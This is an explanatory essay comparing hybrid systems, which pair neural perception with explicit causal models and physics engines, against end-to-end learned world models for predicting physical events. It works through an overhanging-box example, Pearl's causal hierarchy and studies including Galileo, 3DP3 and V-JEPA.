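# Causal models on top of neural perception: the case for safer AI in the physical world, and the evidence

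## What recognition gives and what a causal model adds

Robots, driverless vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world must work out from camera images what is in front of them and what will happen next, including what will happen if they act. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, have become very good at recognition, but people disagree about whether they should also do the predicting. One proposal is a hybrid system. A perception network turns the images into a list of objects, and an explicit causal model, such as a physics program like those used in video games, uses the list to compute what happens next. Rival approaches have a network learn the physics too, either as a whole or through causal variables that it finds for itself.

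A cardboard box 20 cm long sits on a table with 9 cm hanging over the edge. If its centre of mass is in the middle, 10 cm from either end, that point is 1 cm inside the edge and the box stays in place. Pushing the box slowly 2 cm further moves its centre of mass 1 cm past the edge, so it falls, even though the two positions look almost the same on camera.

### What a perception network puts out

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presented a network from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and finds every matching object in an image or short video. For each object it returns a mask, which is the set of pixels belonging to the object, and an identity that stays with the object from frame to frame. It also scores each detection by multiplying two estimates, how likely the named thing is to appear anywhere in the picture and how likely this particular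 candidate is to be an example of it. The network processes an image with more than a hundred objects in 30 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor.

Robot software receives much the same items. In *GaP* (2026), a system in which AI agents assemble robot programs, the SAM 3 tracker returns a mask, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a confidence and a flag for whether the object is present with each update. *TOC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well video models track objects, stores the same four items for every frame, along with an object number and a label.

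For the table scene, the output might list object 1 as "box", with its outline and a score of 0.97, and object 2 as "table", with its outline and a score of 0.99. With a depth camera, another program can convert the outlines to centimetres and calculate the 9 cm overhang. The 0.97 applies only to the box's label and outline, and nothing in the output gives the probability that the box will stay where it is.

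### What the list leaves out

*When it all falls down*, a psychological study of how people judge physical scenes, gives a fuller list: which objects support which, whether objects that touch are attached or free to move, and how heavy, hard and slippery each one is. Even that list describes a single moment, not what would happen if something were pushed.

Networks can guess some of these properties from appearance. *PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that takes a single photograph and predicts friction, hardness, stiffness and density at every pixel, plus a mass for the whole object. On 100 household products not used in training, its mass estimates were off by 4.73 kg on average, against 5.96 kg for the best earlier method. The smaller of the predicted and true masses averaged about 0.66 of the larger, so errors by a factor of one and a half are common. The training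 labels help explain these errors. A vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and answers in text, picked a material for each part from a list of twelve, and an engineering table supplied the density and friction. The network therefore learned what objects with a given appearance are usually like. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that appearance can mislead, and a sealed carton is an especially bad case because the cardboard looks the same whichever end the hammer is in.

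Giving a VLM more evidence does not necessarily improve its estimates. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a VLM estimated the masses of five objects from an image with an average error of about 150 g. Adding the torque readings from the robot's joints, the object's name, or both made no significant difference. The robot instead gets its masses from separate code that computes them from the sensor readings.

A robot can often estimate an object's hidden physical properties better by touch than by sight, but it has to act on the object first. In *PhyPush*, Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) argue that vision alone cannot fully reveal mass and friction, and have a robot push the object once. Just after contact, the object accelerates, and Newton's second law relates its motion to its mass. Once it slides steadily, friction governs its motion. A network estimates both properties from the speed of the robot's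 hand. But the method assumes that the centre of mass is at the geometric centre, which is uncertain for the overhanging box. In *Before the Tipping Point*, Hyland, Xiao and Onal (2026) estimate the centre of mass itself. Their robot tips an unknown object slightly, records force against angle, and pulls back before the object topples. It recovers the mass and the height of the centre of mass to within about 5 percent.

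### A causal model of the box

A causal model is a set of variables and an account of which ones cause which others. The most exact version is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables the model explains; a function for each explained variable that computes its value from its causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

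For the box, let *d* be the distance by which the centre of mass lies off the middle, counted outward, towards the drop. Nobody can see *d*. Suppose that it is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 cm. The person who put the box down chose the overhang, and that choice is a background factor too. The explained variables then have these equations, in centimetres:

- overhang *h* = whatever the person chose
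- distance of the centre of mass past the edge, *m* = *h* + *d* − 10
- fall = yes if *m* is above 0, otherwise no

When *d* = 0, the box stays if *h* = 9 (*m* = −1) and falls if *h* = 11 (*m* = 1).

In these equations, changing a variable changes its effects but not its causes. The algebra can be rearranged to give *d* = *m* − *h* + 10, but sliding a box along a table does not move the hammer inside it. An intervention, written do(*h* = 11), replaces the equation for *h* with *h* = 11 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), forcing the flame down to low makes the meat come out rarer but does not move the gas knob.

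### Seeing, doing and looking back

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining how things would have gone otherwise).

The probability of a fall when we observe a 9 cm overhang, P(fall | *h* = 9), is easy to confuse with the probability when we set the overhang to 9 cm, P(fall | do(*h* = 9)). The two are equal if the person who put the boxes out knew nothing about their contents. At 9 cm, a box falls only if *d* is above 1, which covers 9 of the 20 possible centimetres, so both probabilities are 9/20.

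Now suppose the person lifted each box, felt where the weight was, and left it only where it would stay. Every box seen at 9 cm then stays there, so the first probability drops to zero. If a robot picks boxes at random and sets them at 9 cm, nine in twenty will still fall. A network trained on film of this table would correctly learn that boxes with a 9 cm overhang do not fall, but that would stop being true once the robot started placing them.

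An observed association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which 74 percent of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who do not. Yet 25 percent of all patients would survive if everybody were given the drug, and 40 percent if nobody were. Doctors prescribe the drug when they see a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and these are the patients the drug helps.

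Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave questions at the next level open, however much data there are. Pearl concluded in 2018 that the learning machines of the day could not reason about interventions they had not encountered. The theorem is narrower, because it concerns the kind of data a machine learns from, and a robot that learns by pushing objects has data about interventions. The theorem places a real restriction on learning physics purely by watching, but it doesn't rule out learning physics in other ways.

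According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), counterfactual questions are typically about the past, while questions about interventions are typically about the future. Suppose someone who knew nothing about the box's contents put it down, and it has just fallen at 9 cm. Would it have fallen at 5 cm? Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for answering such questions.

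1. Abduction: infer the hidden cause from what happened. The box fell at 9 cm, so *d* was above 1. The possible values shrink from a range of 20 cm to the 9 cm between 1 and 10, all still equally likely.
2. Action: change what the question changes. Replace the equation for the overhang with *h* = 5 and leave the rest of the model alone, including the new knowledge about *d*.
3. Prediction: work the equations forward again. At 5 cm a fall needs *d* above 5, which covers 5 of the remaining 9 cm.

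The answer is 5/9, or about 56 percent. Before anyone saw the fall, it would have been 5/20, or 25 percent. The lower figure is still right for a fresh box, and it is also the result if the calculation skips abduction. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which the procedure handles questions about interventions if abduction is left out and questions about observations if the action is left out.

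If the box had instead stayed at 9 cm, *d* would be at most 1, and pushing 2 cm further would topple the box only if *d* were between −1 and 1. That is 2 of the 11 centimetres still possible for *d*, or 18 percent. The same push was certain to topple the box with its weight in the middle. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the position of the weight assumed in the model, which no camera recorded.

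Reasoning about a past event can also help predict a future one. Bareinboim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to patients who went untreated and died, whose cases can't be rerun, but a robot can put a box back on the table. If the box's contents have not shifted, it has a 5/9 chance of falling when the robot sets it down at 5 cm. A robot without the first step would estimate the risk at less than half of that.

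### Why a physics engine counts as a causal model

A physics engine is a program that computes how objects move and collide from a scene state, which lists the objects with their positions, motions and physical properties at one moment. It computes each new state by taking the old state and adding a small time step multiplied by the rate of change that the laws of motion dictate. The engine contains no causal diagram, but Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that one can read the causal structure directly from equations in this form, because they show which quantities determine the future of which others. This holds only if the equations describe the real mechanisms and do not merely fit the motion. Every time step then amounts to a set of structural equations, with masses, friction and centres of mass as background variables.

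A user intervenes by overwriting an entry in the state and running the program again. Researchers already make test questions this way. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) creates its counterfactual cases by taking a recorded moment, changing a chosen variable such as a position or velocity, and simulating what comes next. The simulator holds the full state, so there is no hidden cause to infer, whereas a robot in front of a sealed box has to infer what is inside.

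*On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines an intervention on a program as holding a variable at the chosen value for the whole run and ignoring every instruction that would change it. Taken literally, this would keep the box at 5 cm forever, whatever is in it. The question was about a box that starts at 5 cm and is then free to move, so the variable to set is its position at time zero. Ibeling and Icard show that some rules of inference that hold for every structural causal model fail for programs in general. They also show that putting a time on each variable, which a physics engine already tracks, removes the ambiguity in their own main example.

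An ordinary run uses one value of *d*, but the box example needs a range of values. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the theory to programs that make random draws, and with such a program we can carry out the three steps by counting. If we simulate 2,000 boxes at 9 cm, with offsets spread evenly from −10 to 10 cm, about 900 fall. If we move those 900 back to 5 cm and run them again with the same offsets, about 500 fall, which is the same 5/9 as before.

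This problem doesn't need a simulation, since a single inequality gives the same answer. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) argues that for many kinds of physical reasoning simulation is inadequate or hopelessly inefficient. A physics engine is one way to write a causal model, but other ways often take less computation.

### Three positions

Schölkopf and colleagues rank models by what they can do. Physical models can answer all three kinds of question, but the researchers list learning them from data as uncertain. Purely statistical models are easy to learn but can answer only the first kind. Structural causal models rank between the two, and learning them is also listed as uncertain. The dispute is largely about how to get the abilities of physical models while keeping statistical models' ease of learning.

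A world model, as the term is used here, is any model that predicts how a scene will change. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that training such a model on observed sequences alone is not enough to establish what would happen under other actions. It also needs something else, such as causal assumptions, a division of the scene into objects, or data that include actions. The three positions differ in what they add.

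| Position | What connects the camera to the answer | Where the physics comes from | What becomes of the offset *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | A scene state with named quantities | People write it down | Present only if somebody gave it a variable |
| End-to-end network | Internal values that training produced | Data, preferably with actions in them | Perhaps encoded somewhere, under no name |
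| Learned causal variables | Variables that the network found | Data, plus assumptions about how causes are arranged | Found only if the data show its effects |

Defenders of the hybrid have to show that perception can supply the quantities their equations need, since a correct law gives a wrong answer if the overhang is misread. Defenders of the end-to-end network have to show that it can handle pushes and objects unlike those in its training. For learned causal variables, it is uncertain whether the variables learned from real video are the ones that matter. A hybrid with no variable for *d* will treat every box as evenly filled, with full confidence, while a network may have learned roughly that boxes are unreliable. But an engineer can find the missing variable in the hybrid and add it. People also disagree about whether this makes robots and vehicles safer in practice, and about whether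 "the weight was too far out" explains what the machine did or is only a plausible story about it.

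## The case for putting an explicit causal model on top of perception

Many of the hybrid's best-known defenders began by asking how people understand physical scenes. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) contrast the view that learning means finding patterns that predict a label or a reward with the view that it means building a model of the world, which the learner uses to explain what it sees, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. They think human thought is mostly of the second kind, but that pattern recognition is still useful because working through a rich model is slow, and a network that has learned to guess the result can save much of the work.

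The Next Web's *Neuro-symbolic AI brings us closer to machines with common sense* (2022) reports a talk in which Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described how to engineer such a system. Neural networks turn sensor data into symbols, the symbols carry general knowledge, and probability handles uncertainty. Many robotics researchers use a physics simulator only to train a network. Tenenbaum wants the finished machine to run the simulator while it decides what to do. The simulator only needs to be accurate enough to pick out a promising action.

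Other researchers have reached a similar position in different ways. Vikash Mansinghka, also at MIT, works on probabilistic programming, which means writing models that involve chance as programs and using them to infer causes from results. Pearl argues from statistics, and lists seven tasks that causal models have accomplished and that he says systems that learn only associations cannot do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also want machines to hold explicit knowledge of objects and causes, but they doubt that simulation should be the main way to use it.

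### Watching is not enough

In one imaginary storeroom, every box is evenly filled. The packer picks 11 boxes in 20 at random to hang 9 cm over the table's edge and sets the rest flush with it. A second storeroom has the unevenly filled boxes and the careful packer of the earlier example, who leaves a box at 9 cm only if it will stay there. That is also 11 boxes in 20, and the packer sets the rest flush. No box falls in either room, so films of the two tables look the same, and more film would not help a robot tell which room it was in. But if the robot sets every box at 9 cm, it will drop none in the first room and nine in 20 in the second.

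This is a small case of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved about Pearl's three levels. The theorem covers "almost every" causal model, meaning that exceptions exist but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that there are no exceptions between seeing and doing, so observations never fix the answers to every intervention question unless we assume something about the causes. The exceptions lie one level up. In models with no chance in them, for instance, experiments do settle what would have happened.

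Researchers get around the theorem by ruling out most causal models in advance, and Newton's laws rule out a great many. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that where a science has found the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, we can get any causal answer by simulating them. That justifies using the hybrid to answer questions about pushes nobody has filmed. But the same laws hold in both storerooms, which differ only in what is inside the boxes and how the packer chooses. An engine with perfect laws and no information about *d* could not answer any better than the network.

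The theorem also leaves open whether people write down the causal knowledge or a robot learns it by pushing objects. Another theorem shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model.

### Cues that happen to go with the answer

Suppose the careful packer seals boxes with blue tape and a careless colleague uses brown. A network trained to predict falls could learn that boxes with blue tape stay up. It would do very well on new film from the same storeroom but fail if the tape changed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts and trace many of deep learning's problems to them. Shortcuts perform well on standard tests but do not carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

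A physics engine has no variable for the colour of tape, so it cannot make this mistake itself, but the perception network that feeds it can. If the network estimates weight from appearance, it may learn to associate blue tape with an evenly filled box, and the engine will then use the wrong weight and predict the wrong outcome. The hybrid doesn't remove the problem, but it does reduce it, because an engineer can weigh the box and compare the result with the network's estimate.

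Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including animals. They recommend better tests and ways of making networks more robust, and do not conclude that networks should be replaced. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a high benchmark score, but a much weaker reason to think that no network could learn the right rule.

### A few laws for many scenes

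*Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2017) compares ways to predict the motion of billiard balls. A program could track every molecule, but that would take far too long. A network could compress the whole scene into one long list of numbers and learn how the list changes. A game engine does something in between. It represents a few separate objects, each with a position, velocity, mass and elasticity, and applies the same few rules to all of them. Objects move according to force equals mass times acceleration until a separate routine detects that two of them overlap, and then a collision rule assigns new velocities.

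Since the rules apply to any object, adding a ball needs no new rule. The programmer also does not have to write down every regularity in advance. Ullman and colleagues give the example of sand and water, each poured from two containers side by side. The sand forms two piles, while the water forms one large puddle. An engine that simulates particles produces both results without a rule about piles.

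They contrast this with PhysNet, a network that Facebook trained on many thousands of still images of block towers, each labelled by whether the tower fell. PhysNet became better than people at judging new towers, but it generalised poorly to towers with more blocks than those it had trained on. It also couldn't answer other questions that people can answer about the same towers, such as which way the blocks will fall or what would change if some were heavier. PhysNet is a decade old and saw only one kind of scene, so it is a poor guide to what larger networks can do. But it does illustrate the difference in design, because a physics engine doesn't need retraining to handle a tower with more blocks.

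The argument applies only to behavior that the laws describe. Cloth, liquids and soft bodies need their own rules and more computation. Someone has to supply those rules, though coding agents (language models that write and run programs) can now draft such models. Game engines also use approximations to save time. Many replace an object's true shape with a simple box around it, and if they also spread its mass evenly through that box, they simulate some ordinary toys incorrectly. Ullman and colleagues describe a roly-poly doll, which rights itself because its weight sits at the bottom. The simulated doll rights itself when given its true mass distribution, but stays lying down when the engine uses both approximations.

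### A state that people can open

In a hybrid, the scene state is a list that an engineer or another program can read. If the robot predicts that a box will stay put and the box falls, the engineer can check whether the estimate of the overhang, the friction or the position of the weight was wrong. Ullman and colleagues describe an engineer who changes the masses of the blocks in a simulation after the simulated tower collapses but the real one stands. She can change one number without changing the others, whereas retraining a network on the same case may also alter its answers to other cases.

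A program can also test the state before anyone acts on it. For example, it can check that two solid objects don't occupy the same space and that a cup isn't floating above the table. A stricter test is to render the image the camera should record if the state is right, and compare it with the image the camera did record.

Large networks have made this argument more important to the hybrid's case by weakening the complaint that networks lack common sense. According to *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Mahmud, Barua and colleagues, 2026), models from 2022 onwards learn a lot of everyday knowledge during training, with no separate store of facts to consult, but this creates new difficulties in interpreting and controlling them. A readable state makes checking possible, but not always easy or sufficient. It is much harder to check a description of a heap of laundry than a list of five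 objects on a table, and a state with no entry for *d* can pass every test and still give the wrong answer.

### Noisy block towers, 2013

The first prominent evidence for the simulation approach came from an experiment with people. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. They then simulated the same towers in an off-the-shelf physics engine. Before each run, they shifted the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side, and added a force about as strong as a light tap. They used the share of blocks that fell, averaged over many runs, as the model's prediction.

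These noisy simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Exact physics, with no shifts and no taps, had a correlation of only 0.64. People's verdicts were right 66 percent of the time. One tower stood under exact physics but was so delicately balanced that it fell in nearly every noisy run, and people rated it among the least stable.

In further experiments the researchers kept the engine and changed the question:

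| What people judged | Full noisy simulation | Simulation with something left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which way a tower will fall | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Whether a tower of heavy and light blocks will fall | 0.80 | 0.63 (all blocks the same weight) |
| Which way such a tower will fall | 0.78 | 0.41 (all blocks the same weight) |
| Which colour of block will mostly fall off a bumped table | 0.89 | 0.68 (obstacles on the table ignored) |

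The figures are correlations with people's judgements. A rival model that used only visible features of the tower, such as its height, did worse in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people's answers were consistent with only three to seven simulation runs each, so the method need not take much computation.

The researchers gave the model the true positions of the blocks, with added noise, instead of camera images. The study therefore tested the causal model in a hybrid system, with a substitute for neural perception. Correlation with human judgments also doesn't measure accuracy, since the exact engine agreed less with people but was correct by definition.

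Yet the noise is useful for engineering, apart from its role in psychology. Suppose an evenly filled box falls if its overhang exceeds 10 cm, and the camera measures the overhang as 9 cm, with a typical error of 1 cm. A single run using the exact measurement predicts that the box will stay. If we instead vary the overhang from run to run by the size of the measurement error, the box falls in about 16 runs out of 100, a risk that a robot should account for.

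### Galileo, 2015

Two years later, *Galileo*, by a group that again included Tenenbaum, moved from drawn blocks to real video. Wu, Yildirim and colleagues filmed about 100 objects of 15 materials, such as dough, porcelain and wood, on a ramp tilted at 10 or 20 degrees. An object might stay put or slide, and it might then hit a cardboard box or a piece of foam at the bottom. From each of 150 videos, the system had to infer two properties that a camera can't see, mass and friction, for both objects.

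1. A standard tracking program, not a neural network, follows points on the moving objects. It supplies their velocities from frame to frame and fixes their shapes and starting positions.
2. The system guesses four numbers: a mass and a friction coefficient for each object.
3. A physics engine called Bullet runs the scene with those numbers and produces simulated velocities.
4. The system scores the guess by how closely the simulated velocities match the tracked ones.
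5. It changes one of the four numbers a little and simulates again. It always keeps a change that improves the score, and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre answer. Every so often it tries a much larger change.

The system makes 75 rounds of such changes from each of 16 starting points and reports the best guess it found. In symbols, with *T* for the masses and frictions, it searches for the *T* that makes this product largest:

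P(*T* | tracked velocities) ∝ P(tracked velocities | velocities simulated from *T*) × P(*T*)

The last term represents the system's assumption, before it sees the video, that all values within a set range are equally likely. The search is Pearl's abduction step, with a physics engine in place of the equations. The engine can then replay the scene with something changed.

The neural network plays a smaller part in Galileo. Wu and colleagues trained it on still pictures of the objects, using Galileo's estimates as labels, to predict mass and friction from appearance alone. Starting the search from these predictions made it faster and improved the fit. On objects outside the training set, the network's mass estimates correlated with the true masses at 0.44. The same network reached 0.71 when trained on measured masses, so much of the error came from the physics-based labels.

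Some of that error is unavoidable. Mass cancels out of the motion of an object sliding down a ramp, and doubling both masses in a collision leaves every velocity unchanged. A silent video of these scenes can therefore reveal at most the ratio of the masses. *A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics* reports a related difficulty in later work, where mass and friction depend on each other too closely for a system to determine both exactly.

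Galileo did about as well as people at predicting where the struck object would come to rest, and at telling which of two colliding objects was heavier. The third and most interesting test was a what-if question. After watching an object on a 20-degree ramp, Galileo and the human volunteers had to judge whether it would slide at 10 degrees. Both did no better than chance, and both leaned towards saying it would move. Wu and colleagues left the reason open, but textbook physics suggests one. An object starts to slide when the tangent of the slope exceeds its friction coefficient, and the tangents are 0.36 at 20 degrees and 0.18 at 10. If the object slid on the steep ramp, its coefficient is below 0.36, but it will slide at 10 degrees only if the coefficient is also below 0.18. A rough estimate of friction can therefore reproduce the 20-degree video quite well and still give the wrong answer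 for 10 degrees. Later hybrids, such as NS-DR on the CLEVRER set of video questions, took up what-if questions on a larger scale.

### 3DP3, 2021

Galileo's scenes had two objects in a known arrangement. To interpret a cluttered table, a hybrid system must first work out where each object is and what is resting on what. Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), including Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, built *3DP3* for this step. Given an image with a depth measurement at each pixel and a list of the objects present, it must find each object's position and orientation (its pose).

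The system represents the table as a scene graph, a tree with the room at its root. An object that hangs from the room can be anywhere, at any angle. An object that hangs from another object rests flat against one of its faces, so the system needs to find only which faces touch, where on the face the object sits and how far it has turned. Even a small scene allows many trees: with five objects there are 1,296. Gothoskar and colleagues wrote the whole account, from tree to poses to depth picture, as a probabilistic program, and the system runs it backwards:

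1. DenseFusion, a neural network from earlier work, proposes a pose for each object.
2. The system draws the depth picture that this arrangement would produce and compares it with the real one, allowing for some stray measurements.
3. It tries changes. It may move an object, or it may leave everything in place and attach an object to a different parent in the tree, for example by deciding that the clamp is lying on the box after all. It tends to keep changes that fit the picture better or make the arrangement more plausible.

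The researchers tested the system on 2,949 real images of 21 household objects. They also tested a version without contacts, which compares pictures but never infers that one object rests on another. The table gives the share of images in which the estimated pose was within half a centimetre of the true pose.

| Object | DenseFusion alone | 3DP3 without contacts | Full 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 50% | 87% | 93% |
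| Scissors | 20% | 69% | 75% |
| Large clamp | 25% | 64% | 68% |
| Mug | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| Tuna can | 91% | 80% | 81% |
| Coffee can | 84% | 79% | 74% |
| Average of all 21 | 69% | 80% | 82% |

The full system did better than the network on 17 of the 21 objects, tied on one and did worse on the mug and the two cans. Most of the improvement came from drawing the scene and comparing pictures, and contacts added only two points to the average. Contacts mattered more when objects were stacked. In computer-generated scenes with one object on top of another, the full system averaged 66 percent over five kinds of object, compared with 55 percent without contacts and 23 percent for DenseFusion. When one object partly hid another, the results were mixed, and on a cracker box DenseFusion scored 59 percent and the full system 37 percent.

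With a looser limit of 2 cm, the advantage on real images disappears, and both systems average 97 percent. The extra precision is worth having for some tasks, such as when a box's centre of mass lies 1 cm inside the edge. However, 3DP3 ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

This is the best early evidence for the fourth argument, because an explicit state let a program catch a network's mistakes and repair them. It is not evidence about prediction, because 3DP3 contains no physics engine. Gothoskar and colleagues acknowledge that it lets objects pass into one another and does not check whether an arrangement would stand up.

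### Does it matter whether people work this way?

Much of this work argues from how human minds work, and a sceptic can reply that machines need not work the same way. Lake and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call it perfectly reasonable to build AI without imitating people, and they quote a well-known textbook on how artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers stopped copying birds and took up wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Their case for learning from people holds as long as natural intelligence is the best example available. Their 2016 list of things people did better than machines included speech recognition, which few would include now.

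It isn't settled that people reason about physics by simulating it. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* finds evidence that people have a mental capacity specific to physical reasoning, but notes that a small set of general rules might work as well as simulation. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people relied on a quick, fairly inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did, and treats the question as open.

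A model that matches human judgments can also match human errors. The block-tower model matched people who were wrong a third of the time, and Galileo matched people on the 10-degree ramp, where both did no better than chance. Ullman and colleagues make a better argument, which is about design. Games and brains both have to predict the next second or two quickly and with little computing power, and robots often do too. But a game only has to look right to the player, while a robot has to predict correctly whether a box will fall.

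The sceptic's point removes the human evidence from the engineering case, but the four arguments remain because none of them depends on how people think. The comparison with flight doesn't count against physics engines either. Programmers wrote them for games and engineering before psychologists borrowed them as a theory of the mind, and their equations are closer to aerodynamics than to an imitation of feathers. However, defenders of a single learned network would point out that the Wright brothers used their wind tunnel to collect data.

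## The case for letting one network learn the physics itself

End-to-end networks go from camera image to answer or action with no hand-defined stage in between. Their supporters can agree that a robot must know what its actions will cause, but they think nobody needs to write that knowledge down, and that a network with enough data will learn a better version than people would have written.

### The argument from scale

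The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the end, by a large margin, and gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, he argues, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. Researchers tend to work as if computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program.

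Some game engines simulate a roly-poly doll incorrectly. This fits the pattern, because a faster computer will not correct the approximations that programmers chose. More data can improve a network's approximations, even if no one notices which of them was wrong.

Chess and Go support the case for a single network less than they seem to. The programs that first beat the champions had the exact rules of the game written into them, and used their computing power to search the moves those rules allow. That is close to what a hybrid does with a physics engine. DeepMind's MuZero is a better example of the single network. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MuZero reached superhuman performance without access to the rules, by learning a model that predicts only what it needs for planning. Still, a program can easily play millions of games, while a robot can't drop millions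 of boxes. The argument from scale therefore depends on a plentiful, easily collected supply of physical experience, and the obvious candidate is video.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has the most developed proposal for learning physics from video. In a 2022 paper, which Zidan and colleagues summarise, he proposed building an autonomous machine around a world model. The model should fill in what the machine cannot currently see and predict plausible futures for imagined sequences of actions.

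A video generator has to predict every pixel in a film of the overhanging box, including the camera noise and the flicker of shadows on the cardboard. Most of that detail is unpredictable, and none of it affects whether the box falls. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a representation, a list of numbers that the network computes from the video. Training favours representations that are easy to predict, so they tend to keep the regular features of a scene and drop the noise. Like a game engine, JEPA predicts changes in an abstract state, but it learns what that state contains instead of having people specify it in advance.

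Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a video version called V-JEPA. Its training works as follows:

1. Take a clip of about three seconds (16 frames) and blank out large blocks of the picture for its whole length.
2. An encoder network turns the visible remainder into a representation.
3. A second encoder, whose settings are a running average of the first one's, sees the whole clip and represents the missing parts.
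4. A predictor network guesses the second encoder's numbers from the first encoder's. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

The training uses no labels, list of objects or law of motion. It risks what engineers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same numbers, making prediction perfect but useless. The slowly changing second encoder is a common remedy, although theorists do not fully understand why it works.

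To test what V-JEPA had learned, the researchers froze it and hid the future instead of blocks of the picture. At each moment *t* the network sees a few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. Its "surprise" is the size of its error:

*S*(*t*) = | predicted representation − actual representation |

where the bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists. The test, known as violation of expectation, comes from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. The network gets two nearly identical videos. In one, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 percent.

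### The result, and how well it has held up

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs from IntPhys, a computer-generated test set. It did so in 66 percent of pairs from a second set, GRASP, and 62 percent from InfLevel-lab, which uses real film. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models that the researchers asked in words to name the impossible video.

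The average scores hide large differences between kinds of event. This table gives mean scores for a slightly smaller V-JEPA.

| What the pairs tested | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Objects do not jump from place to place (IntPhys) | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 84% | 52% |
| Objects stay on a platform and fall off its edge (GRASP) | 98% | 58% |
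| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 75% | 55% |
| Objects do not change course by themselves (GRASP) | 62% | 54% |
| Hidden objects still exist (InfLevel-lab) | 72% | 53% |

V-JEPA was not significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. These events matter most to a robot that pushes things. The 98 percent for platforms doesn't show that V-JEPA can handle the overhanging box, because a network can learn that a box shouldn't hover in mid-air without learning where its centre of mass is.

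Garrido and colleagues also trained the network on only 128 hours of unique video, replayed many times, and it still scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys property. A version with 115 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored above 85 percent. The researchers conclude that a machine does not need built-in knowledge of objects to acquire intuitive physics, and their result is direct evidence against the claim that somebody has to supply that knowledge first. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. When trained on clips of people handling objects in short, set ways, the network scored close to chance.

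A robot can't compare what it sees with a matching impossible version. When the researchers scored videos one at a time by the peak surprise in each, V-JEPA's error rate rose to between 19 and 30 percent, depending on the property. People still did slightly worse on the same task, with error rates of 24 to 38 percent.

Later work casts doubt on the 98 percent figure. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, rebuilt IntPhys to remove a shortcut created by the way the videos were rendered. On the new version, their own world model scored 70.8 percent, about as well as the best other models they tested, which included V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues tested different networks, but a successor is unlikely to be worse, so a good part of the 98 percent probably came from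 the shortcut.

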